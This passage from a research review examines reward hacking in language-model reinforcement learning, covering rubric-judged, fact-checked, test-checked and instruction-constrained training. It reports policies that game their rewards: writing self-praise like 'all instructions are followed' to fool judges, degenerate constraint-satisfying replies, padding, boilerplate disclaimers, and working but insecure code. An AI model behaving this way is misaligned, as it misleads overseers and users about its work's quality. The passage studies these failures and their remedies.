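A user who keeps all code that passes the functional tests would get two to three times as many insecure features from the newer model. Some of the older model's broken solutions were probably insecure too, but this user would have discarded them. Undetected errors can therefore rise even if the newer model writes no more insecure code than the older one.

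Detecting relocation requires comparing models on the same tasks, which Zhao and colleagues did for the tasks that all four models in their study had solved. Averaged over the frameworks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of the newer Gemini 3 Pro's. They conclude that current training improves function much more than security. Gemini 3 Pro's lower figure would fit relocation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any framework, so the difference amounts to a few tasks in each. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro was the more secure model.

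Results from later models provide some evidence that errors do not move to the properties that tests leave unchecked. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that more capable ones wrote more secure and more maintainable code, though not more efficient code. Even so, the best agents wrote working but insecure code for about 40% of SusVibes tasks, close to Claude 4 Sonnet's 45%.

Asking a model for secure code can make the code less likely to work. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list the likely vulnerabilities before it started, the share of its solutions that were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this trade-off when two tasks compete for attention.

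### Training runs that reward more than function

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested code for security as well as function during training, which bears on whether training must involve the same trade-off. They first taught Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, to imitate examples of secure coding, planning for security and writing security tests. They then trained it with a reward of 0.5 for code that passed only the functional tests and 1 for code that also passed the security tests, with penalties for code that failed both.

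On 420 held-out web application tasks, the share of solutions that worked rose from 33.7% to 51.0%, and the share that were both working and secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%. Most of the improvement came from the imitation stage. The model also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 60.9% to 63.4%, so it did not give up test performance for security. The insecure share of its working solutions fell from 45% to 33%. But because many more solutions worked, those that worked but were insecure rose slightly, from 15% to 17% of all tasks.

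The training may have helped with types of vulnerability it never covered. On 140 tasks from another benchmark that involved only such types, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 10.7% to 17.9%, while the share that worked rose from 31.4% to 39.3%. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on functional tests alone, so their results don't show how that training would have affected security.

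In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Xiaomi model. One was rewarded only for passing tests. For the other, a model judge also ranked the passing solutions by quality, and better ones received more credit. The judge considered whether each solution used a suitable approach, made only necessary changes, avoided side effects and followed the project's conventions. If half the attempts at a task pass, training on tests alone gives each passing attempt a credit of 0.5, the amount by which its score exceeds the group's average. If the judge then gives half of the passing attempts a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.4, their credits become about 0.71 and 0.29. The total credit stays the same, and failing attempts can't gain from good style.

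After 28 training steps, the model whose reward combined test results with a quality ranking solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 50.2% for the model rewarded only on tests. It also averaged 4.03 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.70.

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the tests-only run was collapsing and had scored 58.5% eight steps earlier. The quality scores cover 30 tasks and include failed attempts, so the tests-only model's extra failures may have lowered its average. Among passing solutions alone, the evaluator, Claude Opus 5, still usually preferred the model trained with the ranking. Claude Opus 5 had no part in this training but used the same five criteria as the judge. Dong and colleagues don't report a quality score from before training, so the tests-only model's lower score isn't evidence that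 rewarding tests made its code worse.

The coding company Cosine penalized duplicated code, dead code and needless complexity in training. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) reports a gain of 5.6 points on a code-quality benchmark but gives no figure for test performance.

Automatic measures of quality can also become targets. Kadam tested a loop in which a model revised its code in response to a static analyzer, a program that looks for suspect patterns without running the code. Compared with best-of-N selection using the same number of model calls, the loop did better only on the analyzer's count of problems, and a model judge rated its code lower for every model tested. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the loop also lowered the share of correct solutions by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt, even though each revision had to pass public tests. That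 loss did not appear on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so Kadam attributes much of it to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training. The lower quality ratings are harder to dismiss, but they come from a language model, not a maintainer.

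## Does adding a model judge to a factual check lower total error?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards with and without a model judge for long answers to factual questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on questions such as "How does a typical credit card's interest calculation work?" The factual check tests whether the claims in an answer are true, while the judge rates how well the answer responds to the question.

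### The check, the judge and the reward

The check is an existing method called VeriScore. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims, software searches the web for each one, and a language model decides whether the search results support it. The search results serve as the reference answer, but the check is less dependable than code that compares two numbers because it relies on language models to split the answer and compare the claims with the results. It also treats a true claim as unsupported if the search finds no evidence for it. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, which made the check fast enough for reinforcement learning.

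The judge is the original Llama model. It writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the policy's answer and picks the better one.

If an answer makes T claims and the search results support F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

where J is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The F/(T + 1) term is close to precision, the share of claims that the search results support, but it favors longer answers slightly. A single true claim scores 0.5, while 50 true claims score 0.98.

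If an answer makes 40 claims and 30 are supported, the precision term is 30/41, or 0.73. With μ at 0.1, the value used in training, winning the judge's preference adds 0.1, about as much as correcting four of the ten unsupported claims. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 through the detail term if λ is 0.01, and about 0.07 if λ is 0.1.

Chen and colleagues included the judge because a policy can score well on precision and detail without answering the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The check rewards each of those facts. They point out that a model reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question would also score very well.

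### Training with and without the judge

The table shows averages over six sets of test questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compares each answer with the original model's answer, so 50% means the two are equally good.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
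| Check | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Check and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Check and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Check, judge and detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Check, judge and detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the check alone, the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than the new ones. Rewarding detail as well raised precision further, but GPT-4o then preferred the new answers even less often. Chen and colleagues read these answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. General statements are easier to get right, which would explain why precision rose.

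Adding the judge to the check raised preference to 54.4%, but precision fell by 1.6 points and unsupported claims rose by 0.7 per answer. A heavy weight on detail brought the problem back even with the judge in place. It also showed that a rate can mislead, because precision was practically the same as with a light weight, but the answers were longer and each contained a third more unsupported claims.

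Some of the improvement over the original model came before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate its own most accurate answers, which raised precision to 55.9% and left preference at 51.0%. From that starting point, reinforcement learning with the check alone raised precision by 13.8 points but lowered preference by 7.5 points. Reinforcement learning with both the check and the judge raised precision by 12.2 points and preference by 3.4 points.

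They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They picked the better answer by precision alone and kept the two answers in each pair to nearly the same length. Precision reached 67.8%, but preference fell to 37.8%. So a different training method led to the same kind of loss, even with the lengths matched.

### Did total error fall?

The fall in preference under the factual check alone is evidence that errors moved to the unchecked parts of the answers. GPT-4o compared the new answers directly with the old ones, so a composition effect can't explain the fall. The 43.5% figure may understate the loss of relevance, because any removal of false claims that GPT-4o detected would have counted in the new answers' favor.

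It is harder to tell whether the judge lowered total error, because a preference rate is not a count of errors. The hybrid reward left 0.7 more unsupported claims per answer than the check alone, so total error fell only if the judge removed more than 0.7 irrelevant statements or other faults per answer. Chen and colleagues did not count these, though the 11-point shift in preference makes a reduction of that size plausible.

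The number of errors that readers miss may have changed differently. Someone who asks about Leon Wildes can tell that a lecture on immigration law doesn't answer the question, but not that a date is wrong. So training on the check alone probably reduced undetected errors, even though it made the answers less relevant. Adding the judge made the answers more useful, but by the same reasoning it may have let a few more errors past the reader.

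GPT-4o played no part in the training, which helps to rule out that the policy had only learned to write answers that the Llama judge scores highly. But GPT-4o is also a language model, and no people reviewed the answers. Chen and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human fact-checking. The average also combines uneven results, since GPT-4o preferred the hybrid-trained model's answers 65.2% of the time on one set of questions and only 47.1% on a set chosen for its difficulty. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the judge alone, so the table can't show how much the check contributes to a hybrid reward.

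Nobody measured caveats or framing separately. In one published example, the trained model answers a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. It notes in its reasoning that its information might be out of date, but doesn't say so in the answer. The check doesn't reward such a warning, and a single verdict on the whole answer can't show how much the omission mattered.

### A reproduction with a tenth of the training

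Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for making models more accurate, including this one. Their precision gains were about a tenth of those published, and their model gave less detail instead of more.

| | Published result | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| Precision, general factual questions | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
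| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 to 14.8 | 12.1 to 10.9 |
| Supported claims, general factual questions | 30.7 to 36.9 | 20.0 to 18.1 |

The reproduction trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.72 in the last 80, so the policy had barely begun to learn. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the result as a test of what a tenth of the training budget achieves, not as a test of the method.

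Their first run left out the judge, so they repeated it with the full reward. The two models' scores on long answers differed by less than two points, and they found no measurable benefit from the judge. But if neither policy learned much from its reward, the check had little chance to damage relevance, which left the judge little to prevent. The comparison provides almost no evidence of what a judge does over a full training run.

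An answer from the run without the judge shows why the judge's weight matters. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do in general. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. The model's average precision in biographies was about 0.35, so with a judge weight of 0.1, a typical answer that stayed on the subject would score about 0.45 even if the judge preferred it. A weight of 0.1 can decide between answers of similar precision, but it can't outweigh a gap this large.

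Amatya and colleagues also counted irrelevant claims, which Chen and colleagues had not done. They used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. On general factual questions, the original model made 4.0 supported but irrelevant claims per answer, and the model trained with the full reward made 4.4. In biographies, the number fell from 1.4 to 1.1. They describe such claims as reward hacking because adding them raises the reward, but the original model already made nearly as many, so this short training run had done little to increase them.

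Chen and colleagues' judge would break even by removing 0.7 irrelevant statements per answer, and these counts also give some idea of whether that is realistic. An answer to a general question contains about four such statements, so a judge would have to remove fewer than one in five. In biographies it would have to remove about half.

The counts are uncertain, however. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They also confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. The automatic counts are therefore probably too high for both kinds of error. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, measured precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking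 of the methods changed.

A test on 1,000 short factual questions measured one kind of caveat, declining to answer. The original model declined 812 questions, got 154 wrong and got 34 right. After training with the full reward, it declined 414, got 534 wrong and got 52 right. The imitation stage had already produced almost exactly this change, so neither the check nor the judge was responsible. On another set of questions, the model's rate of declining rose from 11% to 37% after training. Even so, an evaluation of the long answers alone would have missed the 380 additional errors on these short questions.

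Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had more success with the factual part. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained four models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. On a 0 to 100 score that combines precision and detail, the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had used gained 6.4 points. One Qwen model gained 1.7 points, and two smaller ones each lost less than a point. These runs suggest that such a reward can improve accuracy in some models, but because the score ignores relevance, they are not evidence that a judge protects the rest of the answer.

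### A program that checks instructions

Training can do damage even when the check is more exact than VeriScore, which makes mistakes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested training with ordinary code as the check. Each prompt combines a request with constraints that a program can test, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. The program doesn't test whether the answer deals with the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, satisfied the five-number constraint by replacing a substantive explanation with "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

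Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations. The check-only reward followed *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the benchmark they used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the training, rated each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it dealt with the request.

| Reward | Constraint score (out of 100) | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 27.0 | 4.51 |
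| Check | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| Check and likelihood bonus | 34.6 | 4.59 |

Quality fell in all five configurations when the models trained on the check alone. This is clearer evidence than the result for factual answers that errors move to the unchecked part, because the researchers scored quality before and after training, and the fall was large. The check was also exact, so checking errors can't have caused the fall. On prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. The models had evidently learned to satisfy many of the constraints by giving worse answers.

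The likelihood bonus is a remedy that needs no judge. The original model calculates how probable the new answer would be as a reply to the request without the constraints. An answer to the wrong question would be improbable. The policy receives a small bonus if its answer satisfies at least one constraint and this probability lies between two reference levels, taken from the original model's own answers with and without the constraints. If the probability is above the upper level, the whole reward is zero, because a policy could otherwise raise the probability by repeating predictable phrases.

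With the bonus, quality stayed at its original level, but the models kept only about 43% of the improvement in the constraint score. That loss is much larger than the 1.6 points of precision lost with Chen and colleagues' judge, but the two tasks are too different for a fair comparison of the remedies. Yoon and colleagues' main comparison also did not include a reward with a judge.

### Adding a second check instead of a judge

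In the factual experiments, rewarding detail made the answers less relevant because the reward counted any true claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded only detail that the question called for. Before training, the researchers sampled several answers to each question from the original model, verified the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the important and relevant ones as a checklist. During training, a language model compared each new answer with the checklist, and a separate model estimated whether each claim in the answer was true.

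They trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations of these scores. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on two sets of questions, the second especially difficult.

| Reward | Precision, first set | Preference, first set | Preference, difficult set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.5% | | |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Checklist | 67.2% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
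| Truthfulness and checklist | 70.4% | 94.6% | 65.5% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone again raised precision and lowered preference. The checklist reversed the fall in preference, so a developer can sometimes protect an unchecked quality by extending the check to it. But the checklist also erased most of the gain in precision, a much greater factual loss than with Chen and colleagues' judge.

All of these rewards also included a small bonus from a general preference model, a kind of judge, with a weight of 0.1. This bonus did not stop preference from collapsing when truthfulness was the main reward. Adding a judge is therefore not enough by itself to protect the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues did not train without the bonus in these comparisons, so the comparisons don't show whether it helped.

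The preference rates need some care because GPT-4.1 was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors fuller answers, and responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training with both scores. The judge's instructions may also explain why one of Li and colleagues' results seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. When Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims to a precision reward, preference on the first set rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the number of supported claims, preference fell. Their judge, GPT-4o, compared how well the answers followed the instructions, a criterion that gives more grounds for penalizing padding.

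### What a judge does without the check

Few studies include a policy trained on a judge alone. The nearest comparison involves FLAME, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced. FLAME uses direct preference optimization and picks the better answer by factual precision if the prompt asks for facts, and by a judge's score if it doesn't. The comparison is between Llama 2 70B trained this way and the same model trained in the standard way, in which the judge picks the better answer for every prompt.

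Training on the judge alone lowered the model's factual score on biographies from 53.9 to 51.6. FLAME's score barely changed, from 54.6 before preference training to 54.2 after. But GPT-4 Turbo preferred FLAME's answers to the judge-only model's 37.7% of the time, whereas the FLAME paper reported 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to use their own reward models because the originals were unreleased, and they trained only once, so they can't tell how much of this gap is due to the method.

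In this comparison, the judge's reward made answers more appealing and slightly less accurate, the opposite of what the factual check did. FLAME uses both kinds of score, but never on the same prompt. A factual answer can therefore lose relevance without penalty, which may be why this combination protected accuracy better than it protected the rest of the answer.

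## What goes wrong in the parts that only a model judge scores?

Chen and colleagues' reward combined a relevance judge with a factual check, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the judge's scores on the answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions using only a judge's rubric scores, so the answers had judged and unscored parts but no checked part.

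They distinguish two kinds of failure. A judge error occurs when the judge marks a criterion as met but the answer doesn't meet it. A rubric omission occurs when no criterion covers something that matters to the reader. The rubric for the discount report gives 3 points for telling the reader that managers chose whether to join. If the report says only that "results may vary between stores" and the judge awards the 3 points, that is a judge error, which a more careful judge would avoid. But the rubric doesn't mention the nine stores that the analysis dropped, so even a perfect judge would give full marks to a report that doesn't explain why they are missing.

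Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, four times, once for each combination of subject and judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers on the same rubrics but never supplied a reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

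### Judge errors

To find out how much of the policy's apparent progress came from judge errors, the researchers compared its answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

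Suppose the judge newly credits the discount report with meeting two criteria, one on causal claims worth 5 points and one on self-selection worth 3. If all three panel models reject the 5-point one, the exploitation rate is 5/8, or 62.5%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

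Larger policies did no better. On medical questions with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Part of the rise may come from chance rather than exploitation. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so some criteria switch from unmet to met by chance, and an inaccurate judge adds more of these switches. As real improvement slows, chance switches make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, so the rate can rise even if the policy has found no new way to exploit the judge.

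On medical questions, the panel's average score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the score the weak judge gave it kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's average score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell back to 27.7% by step 450. So the later training was useless or slightly harmful, but the policy still met more criteria than it had at the start. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% on HealthBench and stayed close to that.

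The 15–28% rate may overstate the strong judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts, and the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the individual panel models did, so some of the criteria that the panel rejected may have been met.

They also used language models to describe 53,447 judge errors and sort them into three kinds. The examples below illustrate these kinds with the discount report.

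| Kind of judge error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the self-selection caveat and its likely effect on the estimate, but the report gives only the caveat |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The report mentions "participating stores", and the judge infers that managers chose to participate |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The report says that the data have limitations, and the judge accepts this as the self-selection caveat |

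The mix of errors barely changed during training, which is weak evidence against errors migrating between the judge's blind spots. Nobody fixed any blind spots during a run, so nothing pushed the policy away from the ones it was already exploiting. Comparing the two judges is a better test. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions, so having fewer errors of one kind didn't produce a surplus of another.

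GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a particular judge error. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated one by planting it themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a fixed format. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to include the feature, and its total reward kept rising while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell.

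The damage depended on which feature the reward favored. In the medical runs, a small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted error. Its score rose only to 44.4 when the reward favored certain words, and fell to 36.1 when the reward favored self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, the model ended below its starting score with each of the three features it learned.

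More harmful exploits can also take longer to appear. On the instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the favored words at about step 116 but didn't begin exploiting self-praise, which did more damage, until about step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds an exploit sooner when the exploit tends to accompany good answers, because training then reinforces both together. Among the early answers, self-praise was less common in good ones than in bad ones. A short training run could therefore look safe only because it stopped before the worst exploit emerged.

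Models can also learn to praise their own responses when nobody has deliberately rewarded it. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their policy was adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high scores. They added a criterion against such self-evaluation and another requiring that the response not be cut off. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, but this kind of fix requires someone to notice the exploit first.

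### Rubric omissions

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. The panel compared both models' answers to 500 questions twice, once with the rubrics and once without. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to judge rather than how capable they are.

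| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These are absolute ratings from before and after training, so a composition effect can't explain the drops. The policy got better at what the rubric rewarded and worse at most of the rest, which suggests that errors moved from the judged part to the unscored part. The effect was smaller in science, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of the science questions.

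A more accurate judge did not push more errors into the unscored part. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Padding is one possible reason, since answers to medical questions grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

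The suspected cause of the remaining decline is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria of this kind, including 49.4% for specific statements. Only 8.6% went to correctness or the absence of a fault. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria for correctness and the absence of faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

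Disclaimers improved more than anything else the rubrics covered. The policy met 25.6% of these criteria before training and 60.4% afterwards, yet its safety rating fell slightly. A typical criterion requires the answer to advise the user to consult a healthcare provider, and a policy can add that sentence to any answer, whatever the patient's situation. In the discount report, "other factors may have influenced these results" would satisfy a criterion that requires a mention of limitations, but it doesn't explain how the stores came to join. A criterion that names the self-selection problem is harder to satisfy with boilerplate, but the rubric's writer has to think of that problem first.

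The fall in factual correctness is more ambiguous. The researchers followed the same questions through eight checkpoints and counted the claims in each answer. When the policy met more presence criteria, its answers contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no correlation (−0.01). If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 40 has four. On the panel's scale, one or two errors should get 5 for factual correctness, and three or four should get 3. The rating could therefore fall by two points even if the share of incorrect claims stayed the same.

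Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

A gap near zero means the policy already writes as it would with the rubric in view. The gap tracked the panel's rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, which gave the researchers a signal for when to stop training. But the gap can't reveal rubric omissions, since it only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the original model when grading without the rubric.

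### How well does the evidence for omissions hold up?

The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria. They also trained only once per configuration, and all the graders were language models. For grading without a rubric, they instructed the panel to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, which partly built in a preference for the original model.

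*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) removes some of these doubts. Averaged over its three training runs, the policy's score for coverage rose by 5 points, while its score for appropriateness, on physicians' criteria that were not used in training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference came from the criteria. Judges from two model families, given no rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. The trained policy wrote four times as much as before. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

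### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the ordinary rubric score as a measure of recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their reward, called FORK, also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct:

recall = weight of criteria met / total weight

precision = sentences that are necessary and correct / all sentences

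reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 favors recall, and a β below 1 favors precision. Suppose β = 1, and 8 of the 10 sentences in a discount report are necessary and correct. If the report meets 80% of the rubric, its FORK reward is 0.8. A padded version with 20 sentences, of which 9 are necessary and correct, might meet the whole rubric. The ordinary rubric score would rise from 0.8 to 1, but the FORK reward would fall to 2 × 0.45 × 1 / 1.45 = 0.62.

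A language model judges whether each sentence is correct. To decide whether a sentence is necessary, FORK gives each criterion one point and divides that point equally among the sentences that help meet the criterion. If four sentences repeat the same caveat, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions and compared several rewards. GPT-5.4 graded the results.

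| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the original model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on criteria about faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
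| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 10.6% to 68.0% on these questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. Its abstract compares FORK with the original coverage reward, but the 10.6% and 22.1% are the results for OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria during training. The ordinary rubric score did worse, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

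These comparisons also test the suspected cause of the decline. If presence criteria did damage only because they outweighed the others, giving more weight to criteria about faults should have helped, but it barely did. Adding one criterion that required every part of the answer to be necessary and another that required every claim to be correct didn't help much either. A likely reason is that each of these is a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer with one unnecessary sentence fails the first criterion just as an answer with fifty does, so cutting 49 of the fifty doesn't improve the result on that criterion. FORK's precision, by contrast, rises with almost every unnecessary sentence the policy removes.

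Training on FORK mostly prevented the damage that training on the ordinary rubric score did to factual correctness and relevance, but it did not improve either one over the original model. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the original, 3.77 after training on the ordinary rubric score and 4.81 after training on FORK. The relevance ratings were 5.95, 4.05 and 5.87. FORK's advantage over the original came from completeness, which rose from 4.83 to 5.73, and safety, which rose from 5.46 to 6.06.

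How often a judge prefers the trained model depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The judge, GPT-5.4, used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues that penalize long and partly wrong lists. When Ryu and colleagues substituted another set of instructions, FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%, and they conclude that its advantage is robust. But the same change raised the win rate of a FORK variant whose answers averaged 6,748 characters from 20.7% to 88.6%, higher than FORK's. They did not repeat this test for the ordinary rubric score, so the new instructions might have improved its result too. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are better evidence that rubric training can make answers worse, because they specify what a good answer to each question requires.

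### Does judging necessity open a new gap?

FORK depends on judgments of necessity, which are its least reliable component. On a sample of answers, the language model that supplied the reward correlated with stronger models at 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity. The quality of these judgments affects the trained policy. When Ryu and colleagues had the model judge necessity directly instead of calculating credits, the trained policy beat the original in only 44.0% of comparisons, down from 68.0%.

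Even with accurate credits, a useful sentence earns nothing if the rubric doesn't cover it. Suppose a discount report has 10 sentences, 8 of them necessary and correct, and meets 80% of the rubric. The policy could add a sentence explaining why the analysis dropped nine stores. No criterion covers this, so precision would fall from 8/10 to 8/11 and the reward from 0.80 to 0.76. The ordinary rubric score would stay the same, so FORK creates an incentive to omit useful caveats that the ordinary score does not.

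The published tests can't show how often this happens. In one test, the researchers deleted the sentences that FORK had marked as unnecessary, and recall hardly fell until they had removed 40% of all sentences. But recall only measures what the rubric includes, so the deletions could have removed an important caveat without lowering it. The higher safety ratings suggest that FORK did not generally strip out medical warnings, though medical rubrics often include warnings. Rubrics for data analysis might cover caveats less thoroughly.

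A policy might also pad necessary sentences, since FORK counts each sentence as one unit regardless of length. Some evidence suggests that larger units leave more room for padding. In the variant that judged necessity directly, splitting answers at line breaks instead of into sentences increased the average answer length from 4,312 to 5,775 characters.

### Changing which criteria count

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) score answers with an ordinary rubric but ignore a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, is then rewarded only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well under almost any selection of criteria.

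GPT-4o-mini judged the models during training, and a stronger judge scored them on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropping criteria slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped.

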